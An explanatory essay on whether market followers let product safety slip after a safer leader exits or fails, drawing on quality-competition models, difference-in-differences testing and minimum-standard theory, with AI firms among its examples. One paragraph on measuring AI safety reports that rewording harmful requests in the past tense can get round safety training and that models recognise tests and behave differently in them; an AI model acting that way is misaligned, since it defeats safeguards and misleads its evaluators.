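# Do cheaper follower products lower the safety floor when market leaders fail or exit?

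## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Products that do the same job are rarely equally safe. One maker of home routers may fix security flaws for years, while another, whose router costs half as much, sends out a few fixes and stops. Many people buy the cheaper router because they can't afford the other one, don't know about the difference or don't care. A maker known for good security can also go bankrupt, sell itself to a competitor or lose its reputation in a scandal, and many of its customers then buy from another company.

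The claim is that the companies that inherit a market leader's customers had kept their own products tolerably safe partly because they had a safer rival. On this view, once that rival is gone, they let safety decline and never restore it.

The *leader* in a market is the firm with the safest or most secure product, which need not be the firm with the largest sales or the best technology. A *follower* sells a cheaper or later product in the same market. The *quality floor* is the lowest level of safety among products that sell in volume, so it excludes unsafe products that few people buy. The *legal floor* is the minimum that the law requires before a firm may sell a product, and some markets have none. *Leader exit* means that the leader goes bankrupt, changes owners or stops making the product, as premium makers of home routers and robot vacuums have done. *Leader failure* means that the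 leader stays in the market but suffers a breach, a scandal or a failed product, as when intruders get into a software vendor's systems. A *downward ratchet* is a fall in the safety of the followers' own products, after either event, that does not reverse.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use "leader" and "follower" in a different sense, to compare firms by capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two competing AI firms in which the leader is the firm with the more capable system. The follower always races to catch up, while the leader races to a chosen distance above a safety threshold and then waits. A firm could lead in this sense and still have the weakest protections in its industry. Chinese developers now lead in open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, but that is also a lead in capability and doesn't show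 who was safest.

### Four things that look alike

AI is also where people state the claim most openly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes what might happen if one developer paused to add protections and others carried on: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a "race to the bottom", in which competing companies cut investment in responsible development until winning is barely worth it.

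These two arguments are easy to confuse, but a race to the bottom requires companies to change what they do, while the market-share version can come true even if every company behaves as it did before. There are four situations to distinguish.

A standing gap means that the follower's product was already less safe than the leader's before any exit, so the gap alone is not evidence about an exit's effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers one reason for such gaps. Participants in a race game could develop safely or unsafely, and those who lagged showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. Because this result is about being behind in a game, it doesn't show what a lagging firm does when the leader exits.

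A composition effect occurs when the average safety of what people buy falls because they switch products, though no product has become less safe. The claim requires a follower's own safety to fall, and a lasting fall is a downward ratchet. A leader may also lower its own standards to match a follower. In that case nobody exits, and the safety floor can stay where it was while the leader becomes less safe. Anthropic's policy raises this possibility for AI, because it separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations that it will not commit to following alone.

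Suppose a leader scores 90 for safety and has 60% of sales, and a follower scores 50 and has the other 40%. The average score of products sold is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. If the leader exits and all its customers move to the follower, the average drops to 50, even though the follower's product is unchanged. If the follower then improves to 60, the safety floor has risen by 10 points, but the average is still 14 points below where it began.

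| Situation | Leader's score | Follower's score | Average of what people buy | Quality floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 90 | 50 | 74 | 50 |
| Leader exits, follower unchanged | gone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Leader exits, follower improves | gone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Leader exits, follower gets worse | gone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Leader stays and lowers its standard | 70 | 50 | 62 | 50 |

Only the fourth row fits the claim, and then only if the 40 persists. Yet the average falls in every row after the first. (The table leaves out the leader's old products, which may sit in people's homes for years with nobody to mend them. That is a real loss, but the followers did not cause it.)

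Economists have long faced the same problem with productivity, because a country's average can change when firms change or when business moves between them. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the change in an average into the contributions of surviving, entering and exiting firms. The exit contribution is the exiting firms' market share multiplied by the survivors' average minus the exiting firms' average, all measured before the exit. In the example, that is 0.6 × (50 − 90) = −24, which is the whole drop from 74 to 50. If the follower later reaches 60, the survivors contribute +10, for a total change of −14.

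When there are several followers, their sales-weighted average score can also fall without any product getting worse. If one follower scores 50 with 30% of sales and another scores 30 with 10%, their weighted average is 45. If the leader then exits and each ends up with half the market, the average falls to 40 because the poorer product now makes up more of their combined sales. Melitz and Polanec divide the survivors' part again, into the change in the unweighted mean (zero here, since it is 40 before and after) and the change in how closely sales go with quality, which accounts for all 5 points. A new product scoring 20 can also pull the floor down on its own if it begins to sell in volume. The cause makes no difference to buyers, but testing whether followers slackened requires scoring each of the same products before and after the event.

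### The before-and-after test

A follower that got worse after the leader left might have got worse anyway, because parts became scarce, say, or because engineers became expensive. The test therefore takes the change in the follower's safety and subtracts the change in a comparable group that the event did not touch:

effect = (follower after − follower before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

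Economists call this a difference-in-differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it by comparing the share of people with insurance in American states that did and did not expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. If a follower's safety score falls from 50 to 45 while similar products elsewhere rise from 52 to 57, the estimated effect of the exit is −5 − 5 = −10. If the similar products also lost 5 points, the estimated effect is zero and the exit probably did not cause the decline. If the follower instead rises from 50 to 55 while the comparison group rises from 52 to 62, the estimate is −5. The exit may have slowed the follower's improvement, but its safety still rose, so there is no downward ratchet.

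The subtraction works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event, though they need not start at the same level. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) describes this as assuming that the change in the comparison group captures every influence on the outcome over time except the event. Nobody can check this directly, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out, because nobody observes what the followers would have done had the leader stayed.

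Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the event. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real difference. One alternative they describe is to assume that any unrelated drift between the groups after the event is no larger than the largest drift before it. If that earlier drift was 3 points, an estimate of −10 implies a true effect between −13 and −7, and an estimate of −2 could reflect no effect.

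The method has other problems when applied to markets. It assumes that nobody reacts to the event before it happens, but a bankruptcy is seldom a surprise. If the followers relaxed their safety efforts a year before the filing, their "before" score is already low and the test understates the damage. The method also assumes that the event doesn't affect the comparison group. The most similar products are the other ones in the same market, but those inherit customers too. A comparison group from another country or another kind of device is less likely to be affected, but it is also less similar. Finally, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty need many affected and many unaffected groups, while a market has one leader and perhaps three followers worth counting. The result is still a disciplined comparison, but its exact figures should not be treated as precise.

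One measurement after the event cannot show a ratchet either, because the decline may be temporary. A follower that suddenly has twice as many customers may answer security reports slowly for six months and then hire more people. How long to wait before measuring again is a matter of judgement, but a decline that is gone by the next generation of products should not count as permanent.

### Measuring safety

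All of this assumes a measure of safety, which usually doesn't exist. Serious incidents are rare, so it takes a long record to estimate how often they happen. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the research, they would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate is 1.09 per 100 million, the chance of *n* miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 275 million. Security incidents are harder to detect than fatal crashes, since the owner of a hijacked camera may never find out. They also cluster, because one attack can work on every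 copy of a product, so a few years without incidents are weaker evidence of safety than a comparable record of miles without a death.

Defects can also go unnoticed. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make a product do something its maker did not intend. A *patch* is code that fixes such a flaw, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) treats installing patches as preventive maintenance, a normal part of doing business. A product may have no known vulnerabilities because it has none, or because nobody has found them yet. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that a failure shows that something is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, and found that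 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time had been there since the start.

Buyers are less able than researchers to judge how safe a product is. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argue that most users cannot tell secure software from insecure software, that even vendors often do not know, and that buyers therefore have no reason to pay more for security. If customers never noticed that the leader was safer, its presence put little pressure on the followers, and its exit would remove little of that pressure.

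Detection also improves over time. Ozment and Schechter counted up to 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code in the parts that each version added or altered, and they note that the figures will rise as people report more, even if the code doesn't change. Researchers disagree about whether software gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods, while Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that it declined in OpenBSD. The problem is worse after a leader exits. The follower now has the customers, so researchers and attackers turn their attention to it, and the number of known flaws in its product goes up, which would look exactly like a ratchet.

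Herley observes that new information can add a security measure to the list of things everyone should do but can never remove one. This biases checklists against a follower whose product doesn't change, because its score falls each time the list grows. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the list constant.

In practice, researchers use stand-ins, which are things a maker does that an outsider can observe. This is consistent with Herley's argument, since an outsider can see whether a product meets a stated goal, though a product that meets every goal may still fall to an attack nobody considered. For software vendors, the usual stand-in is time to patch, the number of days between a report of a flaw and its fix. Big vendors fix flaws all year, so there are many cases to measure. But Anderson and Moore cite work by Arora and colleagues in which vendors produced fixes faster after a flaw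 became public, so a change in how researchers publish flaws can shift the figure without any change in how much the vendor cares.

For Android phones, the natural measure is how long a phone gets updates, either the support period the maker promises or the time patches actually keep arriving. This is easy to compare across brands but does not measure the quality of the patches. For routers and cameras, researchers can inspect hardening, the protective features in a device's software that make flaws harder to exploit, such as shuffling where a program keeps things in memory. They can do this on old and new devices without waiting for an attack, which suits a before-and-after test, though weak hardening does not prove that a device has an exploitable flaw.

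For AI models, the stand-in for safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Bengio and colleagues report that simply rewording a harmful request, for example in the past tense, can get round a model's safety training, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A lower refusal rate on the same set of requests is therefore a fairly good sign that safeguards have weakened, but a high rate is much weaker evidence that they are strong.

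## What models of quality competition predict when the leader leaves

In some markets, all buyers agree on which product is better but differ in how much they would pay for the difference. Economists call this *vertical differentiation*, and it applies to safety whenever buyers can see how safe a product is. The basic theory predicts that the follower improves its product when the leader leaves, contrary to the claim that the safety floor falls.

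Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, set out the model that much later work builds on. In their model, firms can raise quality at no cost up to a ceiling, which is unrealistic for security, where improving a product requires paying engineers. Motta (1993), in *Endogenous Quality Choice*, analysed one version in which quality has a fixed cost and another in which higher quality raises the cost of producing each unit. Alvisi (2000), in *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, gives numerical results for the fixed-cost version, which is used here.

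### Two firms, two qualities

Two firms sell one product each. They first choose quality and then, having seen each other's quality, choose prices. Quality comes first because a firm can change a price much faster than a design. A buyer with taste *t* for quality gains *t* × *s* − *p* from a product of quality *s* at price *p*. She buys the product that gives her the larger gain, or nothing if both would leave her worse off. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 60% of people have a taste above 0.4. A firm pays *s*²/2 once to reach quality *s*, and extra units cost nothing to make. This is roughly the position of a software company, whose security team costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

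The solution runs backwards, from prices to quality. Call the leader's quality and price *s*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub>, and the follower's *s*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub>. The buyer who is indifferent between the two products has taste (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>)/(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>), and everyone above her buys from the leader. The buyer who is indifferent between the cheap product and nothing has taste *p*<sub>L</sub>/*s*<sub>L</sub>, and the follower sells to everyone between these two people. Each firm sets the price that maximises its revenue given the other's price:

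*p*<sub>H</sub> = (*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub> + *p*<sub>L</sub>)/2 and *p*<sub>L</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub>*s*<sub>L</sub>/(2*s*<sub>H</sub>)

Solving the two together gives:

*p*<sub>H</sub> = 2*s*<sub>H</sub>(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>) and *p*<sub>L</sub> = *s*<sub>L</sub>(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)

Both prices go to zero as the two products' qualities converge, because firms selling nearly identical products can compete only on price. The central idea in Shaked and Sutton's paper is that firms choose different qualities to avoid this price war.

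Multiplying price by sales gives the revenues, 4*s*<sub>H</sub>²(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)² for the leader and *s*<sub>H</sub>*s*<sub>L</sub>(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)² for the follower. Each firm raises its quality until a little more would bring in exactly as much revenue as it costs. With a cost of *s*²/2, the cost of a little more quality is *s*, so the two conditions are:

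4*s*<sub>H</sub>(4*s*<sub>H</sub>² − 3*s*<sub>H</sub>*s*<sub>L</sub> + 2*s*<sub>L</sub>²)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)³ = *s*<sub>H</sub>

*s*<sub>H</sub>²(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − 7*s*<sub>L</sub>)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)³ = *s*<sub>L</sub>

If *r* is the leader's quality divided by the follower's, dividing one condition by the other gives 4*r*³ − 23*r*² + 12*r* − 8 = 0, so *r* ≈ 5.25. The leader's quality is then about 0.253 and the follower's about 0.048, matching Alvisi's figures. The leader charges 0.108 and sells to 52% of people. The follower charges 0.010 and sells to 26%, and the other 21% buy nothing. After paying for quality, the leader earns about 0.0244 and the follower about 0.0015, a sixteenth as much.

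### Taking the leader away

Suppose the leader goes bankrupt and the follower can't yet change its product, so its quality stays at 0.048. With no competitor, the follower raises its price from 0.010 to 0.024 and sells to half the population. The quality floor stays the same, but the average quality of what people buy falls from 0.185 to 0.048, only because the leader's better product is no longer sold.

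A lone firm with quality *s* maximizes revenue by charging *s*/2, which sells to half the population and brings in *s*/4. After subtracting the cost of quality, its profit is *s*/4 − *s*²/2, which is highest at *s* = 0.25. Given time, the surviving follower will therefore redesign its product, raising its quality fivefold to almost exactly the leader's old level.

The follower improves after the leader leaves because higher quality no longer brings it into closer price competition with a better product, which had taken away most of the gain. With the leader present, the follower's marginal revenue from quality is (4 − 7*x*)/(4 − *x*)³, where *x* is its quality as a share of the leader's. This is at most 1/16, reached only when *x* is zero. Once the follower is alone, its marginal revenue from quality is 1/4, at least four times as much. The follower therefore improves under any fixed cost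 that rises ever more steeply with quality, not only *s*²/2.

The floor rises partly because the cheap product is gone, and buyers as a group are worse off. The survivor now charges 0.125, so people with a taste between about 0.21 and 0.5, who used to buy something, buy nothing. Buyers' total gain falls from about 0.043 before the exit to 0.031 after it, a loss of 28%.

If a new firm with the same costs then enters, the market returns to its original pair of qualities. If the survivor is still stuck at 0.048, the newcomer's best choice is 0.253. If the survivor has already moved up to 0.25, the newcomer enters at about 0.048, and the quality floor falls from 0.25 to 0.048 although no firm has made its product worse. Someone who began measuring after the survivor's redesign could mistake this drop for followers cutting quality. Alvisi notes that a firm can always enter such a market profitably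 with a very low quality unless entry itself has a cost. Here the bottom position is worth only 0.0015, so a modest entry cost would leave it empty.

The survivor may also be worse at making safe products than the leader was, which could be why it was the follower. Suppose quality *s* costs it *s*² rather than *s*²/2. The equation for the ratio of the leader's quality to the follower's becomes 4*r*³ − 39*r*² + 24*r* − 16 = 0, so *r* ≈ 9.14, and before the exit the leader has quality 0.251 and the follower 0.027. After the exit, the survivor maximises *s*/4 − *s*² and chooses 0.125. Its quality more than quadruples, but the best product on sale has about half the quality of the best one before.

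| Situation | Best product | Quality floor | Average of what people buy | Share of people who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, both firms | 0.253 | 0.048 | 0.185 | 79% |
| Leader gone, survivor can't change | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 50% |
| Leader gone, survivor redesigns | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| Leader gone, new firm enters | 0.253 | 0.048 | 0.185 | 79% |
| Follower's quality costs double, both firms | 0.251 | 0.027 | 0.177 | 77% |
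| Same follower alone, after redesign | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |

The survivor also raises its quality if higher quality adds to the cost of each unit, as a better chip in each camera would. If each unit costs *s*² to make, the same calculation gives a quality of 0.410 for the leader and 0.199 for the follower, while a firm alone in the market chooses 1/3.

All these versions treat a product with no quality as worthless, which is an odd assumption for safety, since a router with terrible security still connects a house to the internet. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, gives buyers a baseline benefit that doesn't depend on quality, and mentions product safety as an attribute that might work this way. In that model, if quality raises the cost of each unit and buyers value it little compared with the baseline benefit, the low-quality firm earns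 more than the high-quality firm and chooses the lowest quality that works at all.

In an example built on Kuhn's assumptions, quality can run from 1 to 2, the cost of making a unit equals its quality, the baseline benefit is 0.9, and tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5. With both firms in the market, one chooses quality 2 and earns 0.114, and the other chooses quality 1 and earns 0.144. If the high-quality firm leaves, the remaining firm would earn 0.327 by staying at quality 1 and 0.301 by moving to 2, so it stays at 1. The exit no longer raises the follower's quality, but it can't lower it either, because the follower was already at the minimum. A legal floor would matter a good deal in such a market, since nothing else would keep the cheap firm from choosing a lower quality.

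### A leader that gets worse but stays

The case for erosion looks stronger when the leader stays in the market with a worse product. For instance, a new owner might keep selling the brand but cut the security team.

In the costless version of the model, raising quality slightly increases the follower's revenue as long as 4*s*<sub>H</sub> is greater than 7*s*<sub>L</sub>, so the follower stops at 4/7 of the leader's quality. Choi and Shin (1992), in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation*, derived this result and found that the follower's price is 2/7 of the leader's. Wauthy (1996), in *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, showed that the result holds only when the keenest buyer values quality more than about 8.66 times as much as the least keen. Otherwise, the follower chooses its quality so that even the least keen buyer buys something.

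If the ceiling on quality is 1, the leader chooses 1 and the follower 0.571. If something pushes the leader down to 0.7, the follower's best position below it falls to 0.4. The follower's product becomes less safe because the leader's did, as the claim describes. The follower's revenue drops from about 0.021 to 0.015, but it would drop to about 0.010 if the follower stayed at 0.571, because its quality would then be so close to the leader's.

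This has two problems. The leader would never choose to lower its quality, because in this version of the model its revenue always rises with quality, so the cause must come from outside the model. The follower would also do much better by overtaking. With the leader at 0.7, the follower would earn revenue of about 0.110 by jumping to 1, but only 0.015 by staying behind at 0.4. The follower would therefore lower its quality under the 4/7 rule only if something stopped it from taking the lead, such as a lack of skill or a poor reputation.

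When quality is costly, a decline in the leader's quality lowers the follower's by less. If the leader's quality falls from 0.253 to 0.20, the follower's best response falls only from 0.048 to 0.045. If the leader's quality falls to 0.15, the follower does best to overtake it, with a quality of about 0.28.

### When buyers can't see safety

Everything so far assumes that buyers know which product is safer. When they don't, which Anderson and Moore think is usual for software, extra safety brings in no revenue, whether or not there is a leader.

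Reputation can fill part of the gap. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how reputations and brand names can make firms keep promises that no court or other outsider enforces. Orosel and Zauner (2011), in *Quality Diversity and Prices in Markets for Experience Goods*, explain that a firm will supply good quality only if its price is far enough above cost that cheating would lose it more in future profits than it would save. In Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, this premium also repays the firm for building its reputation.

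The size of the premium follows from a short calculation. Orosel and Zauner (2004), in *Vertical Product Differentiation When Quality Is Unobservable to Buyers*, assume that in each period there is some chance φ that a test reveals a cheat, who then loses all future business. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost per unit of the promised quality, *c*<sub>0</sub> the cost of the worst quality, and ρ the interest rate. A cheat saves *c* − *c*<sub>0</sub> now and risks future profits worth (*p* − *c*)/ρ. Honesty pays if:

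*p* − *c* ≥ (*c* − *c*<sub>0</sub>) × ρ/φ

Suppose security updates cost a maker $6 per device per year, the interest rate is 10%, and there is a 20% chance each year that someone notices if the updates are missing. The maker must earn at least 6 × 0.1/0.2 = $3 per device above its costs, or skipping the updates will be more profitable. If the chance of detection is only 2%, it must earn $30. When flaws can go unnoticed for years, the price of trustworthy products can be far above what they cost to make.

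Orosel and Zauner (2004) show that a market sometimes offers only the lowest quality, even though buyers would pay what better quality costs to produce, because they won't pay the premium on top of that cost. In a later paper they show that, for a large class of buyers' preferences, a market offers only the lowest and the highest quality. Their example is food, where shops sell ordinary and organic produce but hardly any semi-organic produce. If a device market works this way, the follower already sells the minimum quality, so the leader's exit removes the only good product without making any other product worse.

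Reputation also has weaknesses unrelated to exits. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, notes that it rewards quality only after a delay, and shows that firms that set quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost*, object that Klein and Leffler's argument requires buyers to know what quality costs to produce. Otherwise, buyers can't tell whether a high price includes a premium that keeps the firm honest or merely reflects high costs. In Rasmusen and Perri's model, good firms spend conspicuously to show that they earn a margin worth protecting.

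The condition for honesty also suggests how a leader's exit might make a follower worse. Exposure hurts a firm only if its customers leave, and they need somewhere to go. Orosel and Zauner note that φ can stand for the expected share of future business that a cheat loses. Suppose there is a 20% chance of exposure, and half the customers would then move to the safer leader. The expected loss is 10% of future business, and the follower needs a margin of $6 to make the $6 of updates worth providing. If the leader has gone and only a tenth of customers would switch to another cheap brand, the expected loss falls to 2% and the necessary margin rises to $30. A follower that used to keep its promises may then make more money by breaking them.

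However, a survivor without a serious rival can charge more, and a larger margin gives it more to lose. In the example, the margin needed to keep the follower sending updates rises fivefold. If its price rose by no more than a factor of about 2.4, as the stuck survivor's did in the two-firm model, the follower would stop sending them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two-firm model assumes that buyers can see quality.

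Liability also supports safety that buyers cannot see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews the theory. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the article. The less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further firms' care falls below the efficient level, and the more liability can raise it. It is unclear from this literature whether a competitor's exit raises or lowers care. If safety research has a large upfront cost, an exit should help the survivors invest, because each has more sales from which to recover it. But firms selling close substitutes may compete for customers by making their products safer, while firms facing few substitutes behave more like monopolists and reduce care to increase profits. Trout also reports that reputation works less well as competition increases, which suggests that an exit could help.

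He also stresses that a firm without enough assets to pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. This applies especially to small followers, and less as they grow. Liability matters most where the victims aren't customers, as when attackers use thousands of hijacked cameras to knock a stranger's website offline. Competition for buyers doesn't give firms a reason to prevent that harm, with or without a leader.

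### Smaller AI companies and weaker demands for safety

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an AI market in which firms differ in how closely outsiders watch them. An established company, the incumbent, competes with one trying to enter. Both want the best performance, but either suffers reputational damage if its AI model behaves too unsafely. The paper sets a stricter limit for the incumbent because regulations are stricter for companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and because the public is more likely to discover problems in a widely used model.

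The AI system in their model is just a linear regression that learns to predict outputs from inputs. Each company chooses what fraction of its training examples to label with the answer that is best for performance, and it labels the rest with the safest answer. The two answers partly conflict, so more safety means somewhat worse performance. Every user picks the system that performs best overall.

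With unlimited data, a model's safety violation grows with the square of the fraction of its examples labeled for performance. Violations here are measured as a share of the violation the model would have if it ignored safety altogether. A company allowed a violation of up to 25% can label half its examples for performance, because 0.5² = 0.25. Its performance error is then (1 − 0.5)² = 25% of the error of a model trained only for safety. A company allowed up to 64% can label 80% of its examples for performance, and its error is 4% of the safety-only model's.

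The entrant can therefore win users with much less data. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that an entrant with no safety limit needs only a finite amount of data to match an incumbent with infinite data, as long as the incumbent's limit binds and safety conflicts with performance to some degree. If language models' errors shrink with more data at a rate of 0.34, as they assume, loosening the incumbent's limit from 25% to 36% multiplies the data the entrant needs by roughly 3.7. If the incumbent's data is finite but growing, there is a range in which doubling it multiplies the data the entrant needs by only about 1.7, and beyond that range the entrant needs no more.

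The entrant's advantage shrinks when it also faces a limit. The entrant can still enter with finite data if its limit is strictly looser than the incumbent's. But halving the gap between the performance levels that the two limits allow multiplies the data it needs by about 8, or by about 15 once the gap is smaller.

Average safety falls in the model because users move to a company that was always less safe. The paper calls this "a race to the bottom for safety", but neither company lowers its standards, since both limits are fixed from the start. The paper leaves open whether the entrant survives in the long run, so the model doesn't directly predict what happens when the incumbent fails.

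The assumptions of Jagadeesan and colleagues' model suggest an answer. If the incumbent faces strict limits because it is big, an entrant that inherits its users will face them too, and its safety should improve, perhaps after a delay while regulators and journalists catch up with its growth. The prediction reverses if people judge every company against the safest one, because the incumbent's departure would then loosen the limits on the remaining companies, and they would use the slack to improve performance. The model doesn't cover where the limits come from, so its result can't settle which prediction is right.

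### Which assumption decides the direction

A follower will add safety as long as the extra revenue is more than the extra cost. The leader's exit doesn't change what an engineer costs, so its effect on safety depends on how it changes the revenue. When buyers can see safety and will pay for it, the follower gets better, because the exit makes an improvement at least four times as profitable in the fixed-cost model. When buyers can't see it, the revenue comes from not losing customers after a scandal, avoiding lawsuits and keeping regulators away. The gain from not losing customers can shrink when their best alternative disappears, while the gains from avoiding lawsuits and regulators can increase as the follower grows.

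The most important assumption is that buyers can see safety before they buy. This is doubtful for most of the products in question, and even where a label makes safety visible, buyers may not pay much for it. There is evidence on this point from connected cameras. Without the assumption, theory allows a follower to get worse but doesn't predict that it will. The answer then depends on how likely customers are to leave after an exposure, and on whether outside scrutiny grows with a firm's size or only ever consisted of comparing the firm with its safest rival.

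In the two-firm model, a new entrant with the old leader's costs restores the original pair, so a decline in safety is permanent only if something keeps that entrant out. One possible barrier is that buyers can't easily observe safety. A company with a safer product can't charge more for it until buyers believe it is safer, so it has to pay to build a reputation before it earns the premium that repays the cost. The leader's place could therefore stay empty for a long time even if many people would buy from a company that filled it.

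## What minimum quality standards do in theory and in child care

A *minimum quality standard*, a law that forbids products below some level of safety, seems the natural way to keep followers from cutting safety. It also affects firms that already exceed it, because they react when their rivals have to improve. In most models, a mild standard raises the quality of both the cheap product and the better one. A strict standard can push the follower out of the market, and in some models even a mild one lowers the quality of the leader's product.

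### A floor in the two-firm model

In the two-firm model with a fixed cost of *s*²/2 for quality *s*, the leader chose 0.253 and the follower 0.048. Suppose a law now requires a quality of at least 0.06. The follower would prefer a lower quality, so it moves to exactly 0.06. By the same condition as before, the leader's best choice is then about 0.255. The leader improves, even though its quality was already four times the legal minimum, because the follower is now closer in quality and price competition is fiercer. The leader regains only about a sixth of the lost distance, because each further increase in quality costs more than the last.

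Buyers get better products at lower prices per unit of quality. The leader's price falls from 0.108 to 0.104. The follower's price rises by 19%, but its quality rises by 24%. Per unit of quality, the leader's price falls from 0.425 to 0.406 and the follower's from 0.213 to 0.203. The share of people who buy something, 3*s*<sub>H</sub>/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>), rises from 78.7% to 79.7%.

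Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed more generally that when quality has a fixed cost and firms compete on price, a minimum standard leads both firms to improve their products. Quality-adjusted prices fall, more people buy, and every buyer gains, including those who would have bought the better product anyway. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger where good products also benefit people other than the buyer, as safety products do.

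According to *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003), Ronnen also proved that a floor lowers the leader's profit and, if it is not too high, raises the follower's. The follower can gain because the law commits it to a better product and the leader responds by raising its own quality further. In this example, the follower's gain is tiny, and a floor of 0.05 already lowers its profit.

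The follower stays in the market only while its revenue covers the cost of the required quality. It breaks even when *s*<sub>H</sub>(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)/(4*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)² = *s*<sub>L</sub>/2. Solving this together with the leader's condition gives a break-even floor of about 0.0962, with the leader's quality at 0.264. If the floor is higher, the follower leaves, and the leader chooses a quality of 0.25 and sells to half the population.

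| Legal floor | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Share of people who buy | Buyers' total gain | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.048 | 78.7% | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| 0.06 | 0.255 | 0.060 | 79.7% | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.096 | 82.5% | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | gone | 50% | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Buyers gain steadily as the floor rises, but at a certain point a small further increase takes away nearly half of their benefit. A regulator who doesn't know the follower's costs can't tell how close that point is. The leader loses from a mild floor but would earn more under a floor of 0.10 than under no floor, so a leader that lobbies for strict rules may be seeking profit as well as safety.

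If buyers can see quality, a minimum standard changes little about what happens when the leader exits. A survivor that can't yet redesign its product has a quality of 0.06 instead of 0.048, and once it can redesign, it moves up to 0.25, as it would have without the standard. A cheap newcomer that then enters does so at 0.06. The standard matters more when buyers can't see safety. Followers may then stop sending updates or fixing flaws once their customers have nowhere better to go, and the standard limits how far safety can fall through repeated declines.

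### Where the result weakens or reverses

In Ronnen's model, quality is a one-time cost. Garella reports that Crampes and Hollander (1995) found that a mild minimum standard still raises both firms' quality and total welfare (buyers' gains plus firms' profits) when quality adds to the cost of every unit. Petropoulou (2008), in *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, also describes their results as similar to Ronnen's.

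But not everyone gains when each unit costs *s*² to make. A floor of 0.22 then raises the leader's quality from 0.410 to 0.421 and buyers' total gain by about 4%, but the share of people who buy falls from 62.4% to 61.5%. The cheap product now costs more to make, and people with little interest in quality pay for an improvement they didn't want. About 9% of the population is worse off.

*Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) finds that a minimum standard lowers welfare under the conditions that let the low-quality firm dominate the market. In the earlier example of such a market, two-thirds of people valued a unit of quality at less than it cost to provide. The welfare calculation leaves out harm to people other than the buyers, which could justify a standard that buyers dislike.

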